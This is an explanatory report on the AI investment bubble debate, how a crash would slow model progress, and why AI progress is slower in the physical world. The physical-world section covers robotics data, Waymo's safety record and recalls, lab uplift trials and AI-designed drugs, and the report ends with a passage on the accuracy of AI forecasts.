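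## Is AI investment a bubble, and would a crash stop progress?

Investors are paying for work that AI mostly hasn't done yet, so the gap between test scores and real work matters to them too. By December 2026, there was good reason to think that parts of the industry had borrowed or built too much, but not that AI investment as a whole was a bubble. A crash wouldn't stop AI progress but would probably slow it, starting a year or more later.

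### What counts as a bubble

In a bubble, investors pay more for an asset than its future profits can justify, usually because they expect to sell it to someone else for even more. Nobody can observe future profits, which makes a bubble hard to identify in advance. Even a crash isn't proof of one. If a company's yearly profit $C$ grows at a rate $g$ forever and investors want a return of $r$, a fair price is

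$$\frac{C}{r-g}$$

If investors require a 10% return, a fair share price is 33 times yearly profit when expected growth is 7% a year, and 20 times when it is 5%. A small change in a reasonable forecast can therefore cut the price by 40%.

Companies overinvest when they build more data centres than they can use profitably. This is a separate problem from overpriced shares, and either can occur without the other. For example, shares can be too expensive even when every data centre is busy.

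### Spending, losses and debt

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan capital spending of up to about $740 billion in 2026, going by the company figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). They spent about $410 billion in 2025. Suppose that what they buy lasts six years and that they want a 10% return. To recover the 2026 spending alone, they would need extra yearly profit, before depreciation, of

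$$\frac{740\times0.10}{1-1.10^{-6}} \approx 170 \text{ billion dollars.}$$

This is only a rough estimate, because some of the spending is unrelated to AI and buildings last longer than six years. But the companies plan to keep spending, and each further year at this level would add a similar amount.

OpenAI, one of the largest customers for all this computing power, loses money. In the third quarter it took in $10 billion and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026), so it spent about $2.10 for every dollar of revenue. Fortune, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier, though OpenAI says it is growing rapidly.

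Zitron (2026), in *AI Is Slowing Down*, argues that the industry cannot finance its plans. He estimates that the 190 gigawatts of planned data centres will cost $9.5–15 trillion, using a figure of $80–100 billion per gigawatt from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. At that price, 190 gigawatts would cost $15–19 trillion. A bigger problem is that he assumes somebody must pay for every planned data centre, when developers routinely drop projects. He also treats an $85 billion share sale by Google's parent company, Alphabet, as a sign that debt is getting harder to obtain. Alphabet may just as well have sold shares because their price was high.

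Zitron's better evidence concerns companies that depend on each other. He lists about $375 billion in Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power and chips, and says that Anthropic can pay for them only if it reaches its projected revenue of $174 billion a year by 2029. If it falls short, its suppliers will also lose revenue they were counting on, some of which they may have borrowed against. Zitron sells a newsletter about the AI bubble, so he has a financial interest in arguing that there is one.

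### The autumn fall and the fund managers' survey

AI-related shares fell sharply in the autumn. The technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite dropped 5.5% on 5 November, leaving it about 12% below its October record. Reuters linked the drop to doubts about financing and returns, and to investors' fears that the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data centre construction. An index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to the finance news site 24/7 Wall St.

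Bank of America surveys fund managers every month. In November, the share who said companies were overinvesting exceeded the share who said they were underinvesting by a record 38 percentage points, Stringham reports. In Kommersant's *Bank of America* (2026), 34% of managers name an AI bubble as the biggest risk, up from 23% a month earlier. The next most common worry was whether large cloud companies could keep up with payments on their growing debts.

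The managers also acted on some of these doubts. The net share who held more technology stock than their benchmark index fell from 37% to 12%, the largest monthly drop since 2006, according to *Fund Managers Cut Their Tech Overweight by the Most Since 2006* (2026). More than half expected at least one of the largest data centre operators to announce a cut in capital spending within six months. But the managers sold less than people who were sure of a crash would have. Overall, they still held more technology stock than their benchmarks and very little cash, and only 3% predicted a recession.

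The survey is weaker evidence than its headlines suggest. It covered 169 participants between 6 and 12 November, according to Eastmoney's *美银全球基金经理调查：科技股净超配比例现2006年以来最大降幅* (2026) ("Bank of America fund manager survey: net overweight in technology shares falls most since 2006"). It began the day after the Nasdaq's 5.5% drop, when managers had fresh losses in mind and may have wanted to justify what they had just sold. It also measures expectations, which tend to follow prices.

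### Evidence against a bubble

Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, had revenue of $115.8 billion in its latest quarter, double the figure a year earlier, and a net profit of $65.3 billion, the news agency Xinhua reported on 17 November. This is an important difference from the dot-com boom, when many listed companies made no profit. However, data centres supplied about 93% of Nvidia's revenue. Its results are evidence that other companies are spending heavily on AI, but not that they will earn the money back. If they cut their spending, Nvidia's profits would fall.

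User numbers are more independent evidence of demand. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September. Google's Gemini app passed a billion monthly users in October, up from 650 million a year earlier, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue almost tripled from a year earlier. Its annualised revenue, including what businesses pay, is about $42 per weekly user. This could mean that OpenAI has plenty of room to charge more, or that most people would not pay much.

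Investors were also still eager to buy after the November falls. Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) reports that the shares went on sale at $83, opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, valuing the company at about $1.75 trillion. That valuation is ten times the revenue Anthropic projects for 2029. The sale is poor evidence against a bubble, since bubbles also need eager buyers, but the money could help Anthropic get through a downturn. It would cover almost two years of losses at OpenAI's current rate.

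Investors are still funding AI, but more selectively. *Can soaring AI avoid a crash landing?* (Mathis, 2026) describes investors who still expect AI to change the economy but want evidence that a particular company will profit. Firmus, an Australian data centre company, pulled back from a planned share sale in October. If investors remain this selective, weaker companies could fail one at a time without a general crash.

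The case for a bubble is strongest for companies that have borrowed to build data centres and have only a few customers, some of which lose money. It is weaker for Microsoft and Alphabet, which have large profits from other businesses and could survive years of disappointing returns on AI.

### Do the buyers of AI gain?

Whether the spending pays off depends on customers. Programmers are a good group to study because they took up AI early and their work leaves detailed records.

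The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) adds that the same research found more new applications in software marketplaces but no matching rise in total use. A simple model can explain the difference between coding and releases. If coding takes a share $s$ of the time needed for a release, and AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast, the number of releases rises by a factor of

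$$\frac{1}{(1-s)+s/2.8}$$

This gives 1.3 when $s$ is about 36%. Deciding what to build, reviewing the code and testing it would take the other 64%. Even if coding took no time, releases would rise by only 56%.

The lack of extra downloads is more worrying, because a program that nobody uses has little value. Some of the new software may be for use inside companies, which marketplace figures don't include. *The Customer Is the Builder* also cites research in which an early gain in speed came with a lasting rise in code complexity, which makes later changes more expensive.

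*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) reports more encouraging results from one company, which had ordered its developers to double their output with AI. At the level of AI use they had reached by April 2026, the 802 developers studied submitted 1.8 times as many pull requests (proposed code changes). Those who had used the tool for about nine months submitted twice as many.

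An order like this gives people a reason to split their work into smaller pieces so that their output appears to double. He and colleagues found little sign of that. Output rose only about 9% when the order was issued and grew after each developer started using AI. The number of lines changed grew faster than the number of pull requests, and the share of changes that the company later reversed didn't rise. But bug fixes grew 2.6-fold and new features 2.1-fold, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones that AI had introduced. Some of the gain also came from longer hours, since developers worked about one more day a month and the share of activity outside office hours rose from 7% to 11%.

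None of these measures is financial. In October, Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, claimed in *No Signs of AI Payoff Outside the Tech Sector* that AI had delivered "zero financial payoff" to American companies outside the tech sector. Lichtenberg (2026) reports his evidence in *AI's boost to the U.S. economy is nearing its peak, Goldman says*. Profit margins and inflation-adjusted revenue per worker are rising at the seven largest technology companies but are flat across the rest of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Slok adds that these other companies have started to treat AI as a cost to control.

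Flat margins don't prove AI has no value. If every firm in an industry cuts its costs by 5%, competition can force them all to cut prices, so customers get the benefit. Margins also average over everything a company does, so they could hide a gain in a few departments. But Slok's evidence is bad news for AI companies, which need customers to profit enough from AI to pay more for it. Apollo sells private loans and other investments that compete with shares for clients' money, so doubts about the stock market may help its business.

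Lichtenberg contrasts Slok with economists at Goldman Sachs, which expects AI investment to eventually raise productivity and profits. Goldman is an investment bank, so it earns fees when companies sell shares and bonds.

### What the national statistics can detect

Official statistics are a useful check on AI's economic effect because the people who compile them have less at stake. If AI were already transforming the American economy, output per hour should be growing unusually fast. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports a high annualised rate, but one quarter is too noisy to rely on, and the rates for the previous two quarters were 0.8% and 1.4%. Productivity rose 2.1% over the year to the third quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

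That is an ordinary rate. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) also puts average productivity growth since late 2019 at 2.1% a year, matching the average since 1947 and exceeding the 1.5% of the previous business cycle. Growth across all businesses fell from 3.0% in 2024 to 2.2% in 2025, even as AI spread. Slok reaches a similar conclusion from a measure that also accounts for how much equipment firms have and how intensively they use it.

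Output per hour in Britain rose 2.5% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to McKeogh and Ortega-Argiles's *Q3 2026*. That was slower than the 4.1% rise a year earlier, and both figures come from a new method of counting hours. Part of the latest increase came from a 0.5% fall in hours worked, which can happen for reasons unrelated to AI.

These statistics rule out a very large effect but not a smaller, useful one. If people used AI in 10% of working hours and it made those hours 20% more productive, national productivity would rise by 2%. Over four years, that is half a percentage point a year, which is easy to miss when the American quarterly growth rate swings between 0.8% and 3.6%. The statistics also leave out most of what people gain from free chatbots at home.

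### Why the gains may come late

Electric motors are the best-known example of a technology that was slow to raise productivity. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David describes factories in which one steam engine drove every machine through overhead shafts and belts. Many owners first replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts, which saved little. The larger gains came after they gave each machine its own motor, because they could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put up lighter single-storey buildings and stop one machine without stopping the rest. Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and about half by 1920. Manufacturing productivity surged in the 1920s, four decades after the first power stations opened.

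Like the factory with one big motor, a company that gives its programmers AI but reviews and releases code as before has bought the technology without reorganising the work around it.

Reorganising can even make productivity look worse for a while, a pattern that Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) call *The Productivity J-Curve*. Suppose a firm's 100 workers make 100 units a day, and it moves 10 of them to redesigning its work around AI. Output falls to 90 units, and measured productivity drops by 10%, because the statistics mostly don't count the redesign as output even though it is an investment. When the redesign is finished, all 100 workers return to production and make 115 units. Measured productivity rises by 28% from its low point, which overstates the improvement because the low point understated productivity.

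The J-curve explains how a useful technology can look disappointing in its early years, but a useless one would look the same. To test the idea, researchers would have to check whether firms that reorganised early went on to become more productive than similar firms.

Narayanan and Kapoor use the same history in *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish new methods, the products companies build from them, people's first use of those products, and diffusion, which requires organisations to change how they work. Better methods can appear within months, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect diffusion to take decades, especially where mistakes are dangerous and firms or regulators want evidence of safety first. They cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI. Most used it rarely, so their use amounted to only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

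### Will AI spread faster than electricity did?

AI will probably spread faster than electric motors did, because people can use it on devices they already own, without rebuilding a factory. A better model can reach a billion users in a day. ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023. AI can also do some of the work of adopting it. For example, old software often keeps firms from changing how they operate, and AI agents have rewritten very large programs in days or months.

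Narayanan and Kapoor reply that counting users exaggerates the speed of adoption. Generative AI reached 40% of American adults within two years of its first mass-market product, while personal computers took three years to reach 20%. But people could try a chatbot for free, without buying anything as expensive as a computer. Better comparisons would be the time people spend using AI and the number of jobs it has changed.

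Some economic data now suggest that AI is affecting more than technology companies. Lichtenberg reports a Goldman finding that employment has grown significantly more slowly in American industries outside manufacturing where more firms use AI. This doesn't prove that AI slowed employment growth, because industries that are already struggling might adopt AI to save money.

AI will probably spread faster than electricity did in work that a small team can reorganise by itself, such as programming. A hospital or a bank has to change rules, contracts and many people's jobs at the same time, and better models help less with that. Investors could therefore be right about the eventual value of AI and still lose money if that value arrives after their loans fall due.

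### How a crash would reach the models

A fall in share prices doesn't make any model less capable. Companies can keep running models they have already trained for the cost of chips, electricity and staff. In a technical halt, by contrast, developers would keep spending but their models would stop improving. Private AI investment last fell between 2021 and 2023, yet OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 during that period.

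A lasting shortage of money would still slow progress. The lags below are rough estimates based on how long construction and training usually take.

| Step | Rough delay after the previous step |
|---|---|
| Lenders ask for higher interest and weaker builders cancel projects | weeks to 6 months |
| Fewer new data centres open | 1–2 years |
| The largest training runs grow more slowly | 3–12 months |
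| New models improve more slowly | 3–6 months |

These steps add up to a delay of about one and a half to four years. The second step takes longest because builders usually finish a data centre once they have paid for most of it. Developers that depend on new funding could be affected much sooner. If OpenAI couldn't raise enough to cover its losses, it would have to cut experiments or training within months, though it might also find cheaper computing power as other customers dropped out.

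The size of the slowdown depends on how far the growth of computing power falls. Total AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. If a crash cut this to 1.5-fold, compute's contribution to progress, measured on Nesov's logarithmic scale, would fall to about a third of its previous level. If compute and better methods had each supplied half of the progress, and methods kept improving at the old rate, AI would still improve at about two thirds of its former pace. Methods would probably slow too, because researchers need computing power to test them. In Davidson's example of a company whose compute stopped growing, progress fell to 40% of its former pace.

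The damage could also spread through the wider economy. According to Lichtenberg, Goldman estimates that rising AI shares added 0.4 percentage points to the growth of American consumer spending over the past year. A crash would reverse some of that gain, leaving businesses with less to spend on AI when AI companies most needed customers.

### What earlier crashes left behind

In Britain's railway mania, share prices peaked in 1845 and then collapsed, but construction spending did not peak until 1847, according to Andrew Odlyzko's *Collective Hallucinations and Inefficient Markets* (2010). Builders still had to finish the lines they had started. The network more than doubled between 1845 and 1850, and many of the lines stayed in use for generations, although the original shareholders lost heavily.

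In the dot-com crash, the Nasdaq lost 78% of its value between March 2000 and October 2002, compared with 12% in the autumn of 2026. Telecoms companies had laid far more fibre-optic cable than anyone needed, and several went bankrupt. But internet use kept growing, and the spare cable made it cheap for later companies to send video and other data.

An AI crash would leave less behind for each dollar spent than the railway and fibre crashes did. Buildings, cooling systems and grid connections can last for decades, but much of the money goes on chips, which companies typically write off over about six years. If the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two years, a new chip offers 5.7 times as much per dollar as one bought five years earlier. A chip left idle for that long has lost most of its value, whereas railway lines and fibre could still be useful after years without customers.

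## Why is change slower in the physical world?

A new version of a program can reach every user within days, but companies have to build a machine before anyone can use it. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, built up a fleet of 3,871 freeway-capable cars over the four years to May 2026. It then installed a software fix on all of them in two weeks, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator.

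Manufacturing accounts for only part of the delay. Developers have much less data on physical action than on text, and a real-world test takes as long as the task. Mistakes can also injure people. Better models greatly shorten some of these delays but barely affect others.

### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 the robotics researcher Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers play checkers as well as adults, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and movement skills of a one-year-old. Researchers call this pattern Moravec's paradox. Hardly anyone can multiply ten-digit numbers in their head, but anyone can draw a box around each cat in a photograph. Computers could do the multiplication in the 1950s but didn't match people at finding the cats until the 2010s, as Erdil (2024) notes in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*.

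Moravec's explanation was evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so natural selection has had time to make these skills efficient and largely unconscious. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, so people are still bad at it. That is why it feels hard, and why a machine doesn't need to be very good at it to beat them.

Arvind Narayanan objects in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026) that nobody has tested the paradox on a fair sample of tasks. Researchers rarely discuss tasks that are easy for both people and AI, such as judging how bright an image is, or tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting share prices. If there were 100 tasks for each of the four combinations of easy and hard, difficulty for people would be unrelated to difficulty for AI. But if researchers looked only at the 200 tasks that are easy for one and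 hard for the other, those tasks would fit the paradox perfectly.

Narayanan also thinks the paradox falsely reassures people that robots will improve slowly. Computer vision was a standard example of it until around 2012, when neural networks running on graphics chips suddenly got much better at recognising objects. Most of the scientific ideas behind them dated from the 1980s. Robotics could have a similar breakthrough.

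He is right that the paradox is a poor guide to what AI will do next. But computer vision improved when developers had both fast chips and huge collections of labelled photographs. Robot makers have the chips but are still short of data.

### Robots need data that nobody recorded

Language models had a head start because people had already written trillions of words. There is no similar record of physical skills, such as how hard to grip a wet glass. Robot makers mostly have to create this data themselves, for example by paying people to steer robots through chores. Generalist AI, a robotics company, announced in November 2025 that it had 270,000 hours of manipulation data for its model GEN-0, equal to about 46 years of a person's life at 16 waking hours a day. It was adding 10,000 hours a week. At that rate, growing the dataset tenfold would take almost five years, although the company expected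 to collect data faster.

More data does help robots, and fairly predictably. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Lin, Hu et al., 2024) is based on over 40,000 demonstrations of tasks such as pouring water and more than 15,000 tests on real robots. Performance in unfamiliar places roughly followed a power law in the number of different environments and objects in the training data, while extra demonstrations in the same place soon stopped helping. Four people collected enough varied data in one afternoon for the robots to succeed at two tasks about 90% of the time in new places with new objects.

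Under a power law, high reliability takes many more environments. Suppose that the failure rate is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of environments, and that 30 environments bring it down to 10%. Reaching 1% would then take 3,000 environments, and reaching 0.1% would take 300,000. A home robot that does 50 chores a day fails five times a day at a 90% success rate, and once every 20 days at 99.9%.

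Robots can also learn by practising, as language models do in reinforcement learning, but someone usually has to put everything back after each attempt. A million attempts at a one-minute task would keep one robot busy for almost two years. A hundred robots could finish in a week, but someone would have to buy and repair them. An AI that writes code can practise on copies of a program that cost almost nothing to create or reset, and automatic tests can grade many of its attempts in seconds.

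Robots have still improved with practice. Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company, trained robots on their own attempts and on human corrections in *A VLA That Learns From Experience* (2025). The training more than doubled how much work the robots finished per hour on some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved their failures. The robots folded laundry in real homes and made espresso on a professional machine. Getting from a 10% failure rate to below 0.1% would take seven such halvings.

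General-purpose robots have also begun to do factory work. The robot maker Figure reported in November 2025 that its humanoid robots had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW plant in South Carolina, in about 1,250 hours of running time over 11 months. Those hours equal roughly seven months of full-time work for one employee. Factories worldwide already had about 4.7 million industrial robots in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics, but most of those repeat programmed movements in surroundings arranged for them. The best general-purpose robots have probably improved since 2025. Companies seldom publish how often a person has to intervene during months of ordinary work, which would be the most useful figure for an employer.

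### How fast driverless cars have spread

Driverless cars are the most advanced robots working among the general public. Companies broke most of their early promises about them, but Waymo now has a large service. It began as a Google project in 2009 and started offering driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) by IIHS, an American road safety institute funded by insurers. Fortune reported that by November 2026, Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week.

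Mileage gives a better picture of the growth. Waymo had driven its first million miles without a human driver by early 2023 (Waymo, 2023), over 22 million by June 2024 (Waymo, 2024), and 127 million by September 2025 (CleanTechnica, 2025). The company's Waymo Safety Impact page has data through June 2026.

| Date | Total driverless miles | Average per week since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 1 million | |
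| June 2024 | 22 million | 0.3 million |
| September 2025 | 127 million | 1.6 million |
| June 2026 | 271 million | 3.7 million |

The midpoints of the last two periods are a year apart, so Waymo's weekly driving grew about 2.3-fold in a year. That is a doubling time of ten months, compared with 3.6 months for METR's time horizons. Growth in the physical world can therefore be exponential too, but a slower doubling time matters a lot when the starting point is small. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, roughly 17,000 times Waymo's recent rate. Catching up would take tens of millions of cars and 14 doublings, which is almost 12 years at the present pace.

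Replacing privately owned cars would be slow even if driverless technology were finished. Americans own about 290 million vehicles and buy about 16 million new ones a year. If every new vehicle were driverless from tomorrow, replacing the existing ones at this rate would take about 18 years. Driverless taxis could shorten this, because one taxi can replace several private cars that spend most of the day parked.

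### Are they safe?

Over 271 million miles up to June 2026, Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is 82% fewer, or 841 fewer crashes in total. Waymo's cars had about 3 crashes with serious injuries or deaths, 95% fewer than the 58 expected for human drivers over the same distance.

The figure for human drivers includes a correction for injury crashes not reported to the police, which Waymo assumes are 32% of all injury crashes. Without the correction, the reduction would still be about 74%. Using their own method, IIHS researchers found that over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report. The second figure varied by city, from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where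 there was little data.

The evidence has two main limitations. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out that Waymo's cars often drive empty, which leaves fewer people to injure in a crash. The IIHS study and Waymo's own human benchmark also exclude freeways, where 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen. So the evidence is strong for city streets, but there is little for freeways, where Waymo has had the most trouble.

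Deaths are harder to study than injuries because they are so rare. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock worked out how far a fleet must drive to prove itself. If human drivers cause deaths at a rate of $\lambda$ per mile, the chance that an equally dangerous fleet has no deaths in $n$ miles is

$$e^{-\lambda n}$$

At an American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have about a 5% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death. A fleet would therefore have to drive that far without one to show with 95% confidence that it was safer than people. At 3.7 million miles a week, that takes 17 months, and Waymo changes its software far more often than that. A company testing a web page can get millions of trials in a day and reverse a bad change within minutes.

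### The freeway suspension

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. The following April, six of its cars drove past signs into closed construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into active construction lanes. According to the recall filing, the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Waymo stopped freeway driving, changed the software and began to resume freeway driving on 25 June.

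The problem came back when three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026), which also reports an incident involving highway patrol vehicles in San Francisco. On 11 November, California barred Waymo from its freeways. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the state called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused freeway rides in all its markets. The company says nobody was hurt.

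Waymo issued two recalls covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). One concerned closed freeway lanes, and the other cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. Waymo had already recalled cars for setting off again before a stopped school bus had finished its stop (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025) and for slowing without stopping at flooded lanes (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026).

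Each of these situations is rare, but there are very many kinds. Waymo can fix one kind and still meet a new arrangement of cones five months later. Software is easy to copy, which is a great advantage, but it also makes these failures worse. A person who misreads a closed lane doesn't pass the mistake on to other drivers, whereas every car in a fleet runs much the same software. That is how seven cars could make a similar error on the same day, and why the state restricted the whole fleet.

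Regulation was one source of delay, but not the main one. California's utilities commission approved Waymo's freeway driving in March 2024, about 20 months before the public could use it. *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways* describes how the company spent its preparation time gathering enough examples of unusual manoeuvres, system failures and crashes. Regulators could also decide faster with better data. Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage but its competitors don't, so IIHS could not calculate their crash rates.

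### Novices in a laboratory

Even when a person does the physical work, advice from AI may not be enough. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had almost no laboratory experience. They had eight weeks to work through a set of biology tasks, and the three core tasks were growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus that laboratories use to carry genes. Nobody taught them the techniques. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the best AI models of the time, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

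Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed all three tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. AI may have helped with growing cells, where 69% succeeded with it and 55% without, and people with AI generally got further through the steps of each task. But both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model, probably because a video can show a hand movement that is hard to describe. The models also often suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials.

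The trial is weak evidence that AI had no effect. The researchers had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core tasks, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. The trial also ended in August 2025, and models have improved greatly since. It is still good evidence that high scores on biology tests in 2025 did not lead to large gains in the laboratory. It is a poor basis for estimating how much a 2026 model adds, especially for an experienced scientist.

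### Amdahl's law

Most physical projects include thinking that AI can speed up and waiting that it can't. The waiting limits the overall gain, just as review and testing limit the increase in software releases from faster coding. This is Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who studied the same problem in computers in 1967. If 60% of a process becomes ten times faster and the other 40% doesn't change, the process takes $0.40 + 0.60/10 = 46\%$ of the time it took before, which makes it only about 2.2 times as fast.

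| Share of the process that AI speeds up | Overall speed-up if that share is 10 times faster | Overall speed-up if that share takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2 | 1.25 |
| 60% | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

The last column shows why a much better model may change little. Once AI has made the 60% ten times faster, even infinitely fast thinking would only raise the overall speed-up from 2.2 to 2.5 times. Any further speed-up requires shortening the other 40%.

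### AI-designed drugs

Much of the time in drug development is spent waiting. Suppose a drug takes four years of laboratory work and six years of human trials. If AI makes the laboratory work ten times faster, the total falls from 10 years to 6.4, which is only about 1.6 times faster. Patients in a one-year trial still have to take the drug for a year, and some side effects take months to appear, however well the chemists understand the molecule.

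Insilico Medicine's drug rentosertib fits this pattern. The company used AI to choose the biological target and design the molecule, and by its own account got from target to molecule in about 18 months, finishing in early 2021. More than four years later, *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren et al., 2025) reported a trial of the drug in 71 patients with this lung-scarring disease. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more than before, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. This is promising, but only 18 patients took the highest dose and the trial mainly tested safety. Showing that the drug works requires a bigger and longer trial.

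AI could help more by choosing drugs that are less likely to fail. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga, Ayers and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the results up to then. In the first phase of human trials, which mostly tests safety, 80% to 90% of AI-discovered molecules succeeded, well above the usual rate. In the second phase, which tests whether a drug seems to work, about 40% succeeded, which is close to the usual rate, though this figure is based on only ten molecules.

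The first result would be valuable if it lasts. Between 2011 and 2020, according to the trade association BIO, drugs passed the four stages from first trial to approval at rates of 52%, 29%, 58% and 91%, so about 8% passed all four. Raising the first rate to 85% would increase that to 13%. Companies would get over 60% more approved drugs from the same number of candidates, though each drug would take as long as before. To make a much bigger difference, AI would have to improve the second-stage rate, which means predicting what a molecule does in a sick person. Biologists still know too little about many diseases to make that prediction.

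### What could close the gap

Simulation is the most direct way to speed up slow trials. A simulated robot can practise thousands of times faster than a real one without breaking anything. *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways* describes how Waymo created artificial freeway scenes and varied the weather and the behaviour of other drivers. Simulation works well when engineers know the physics and can list the situations that matter. Soft or slippery objects are harder to simulate because their movements are hard to calculate, and a simulator can't test a car on a situation that nobody thought to include. A simulator could replace most road testing only if it could predict how often real cars fail, including on roads the developers had not yet seen.

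Weather forecasting is the best example of AI learning quickly about the physical world. *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) describes GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model trained on 39 years of reconstructed weather. GraphCast produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute and beat the leading conventional system on 90% of the quantities tested. The European forecasting centre that runs the conventional system put its own AI model into regular service in February 2025. But weather agencies had already spent decades collecting the data, and every forecast can be checked against the actual weather a few days later. A bad test forecast also harms nobody as long as people keep using the old system alongside the new one. Other fields could copy this success if they built similar records first. For household robots, that would mean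 millions of hours of varied, comparable data, including failures.

AI can also design hardware. In *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (2021), Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues at Google reported that AI could arrange the parts of a chip in under six hours, a task that takes engineers months. Other researchers have disputed how much better its layouts are. Even if the layouts are excellent, a factory still needs months to make the chip. If a project takes 24 months and AI removes three months of layout work, the project goes only 1.14 times as fast. Better designs can still help, since a more efficient chip does more work for its whole life. But for new generations of hardware to arrive much faster, AI would have to shorten testing and manufacturing too.

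The most ambitious argument is that robots could build robots. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Hadshar and Davidson expect AI to first make human workers more productive by directing them closely. Robots would then take over the physical work, including building more robots. If one robot could make another in a year, counting its share of the mines, factories and power plants involved, the number of robots would double every year, growing from 100,000 to over 100 million in ten years. If half the robots broke down each year, the number would grow only 1.5-fold a year, and the same increase would take 17 years.

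Amdahl's law also applies here. If people still had to do 10% of the work on each robot, the available human labour could support at most ten times as many robots as people could build alone. Growth would stall at that limit until there were more workers or robots took over the last tenth. For robots to keep building more robots, they therefore need to be reliable enough to do nearly every job in the supply chain, including repairing each other. A robot that fails at one chore in ten is far less reliable than this requires.

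## How accurate have forecasts of AI progress been?

Since 2021, forecasts of AI's test scores have mostly been too low. Forecasts about physical technology have more often been too optimistic, and so have promises to release AI products by a given date. For example, companies mostly failed to keep their promises about self-driving cars. It is therefore misleading to say that experts always underestimate AI.

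### Benchmarks and mathematics

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity with 169 participants. Some were experts in the subjects covered, and others were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Four of the results concerned AI tests, and the table shows how likely each group had considered them.

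| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Four unlikely outcomes are stronger evidence of poor forecasting than one, since events with a 2% chance do sometimes happen. If the four were independent, their joint probability would be about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' estimates and about 1 in 500 by the experts'. They weren't independent, because a single wrong belief about the pace of AI would make all four forecasts wrong, but the superforecasters must still have held that belief with far too much confidence.

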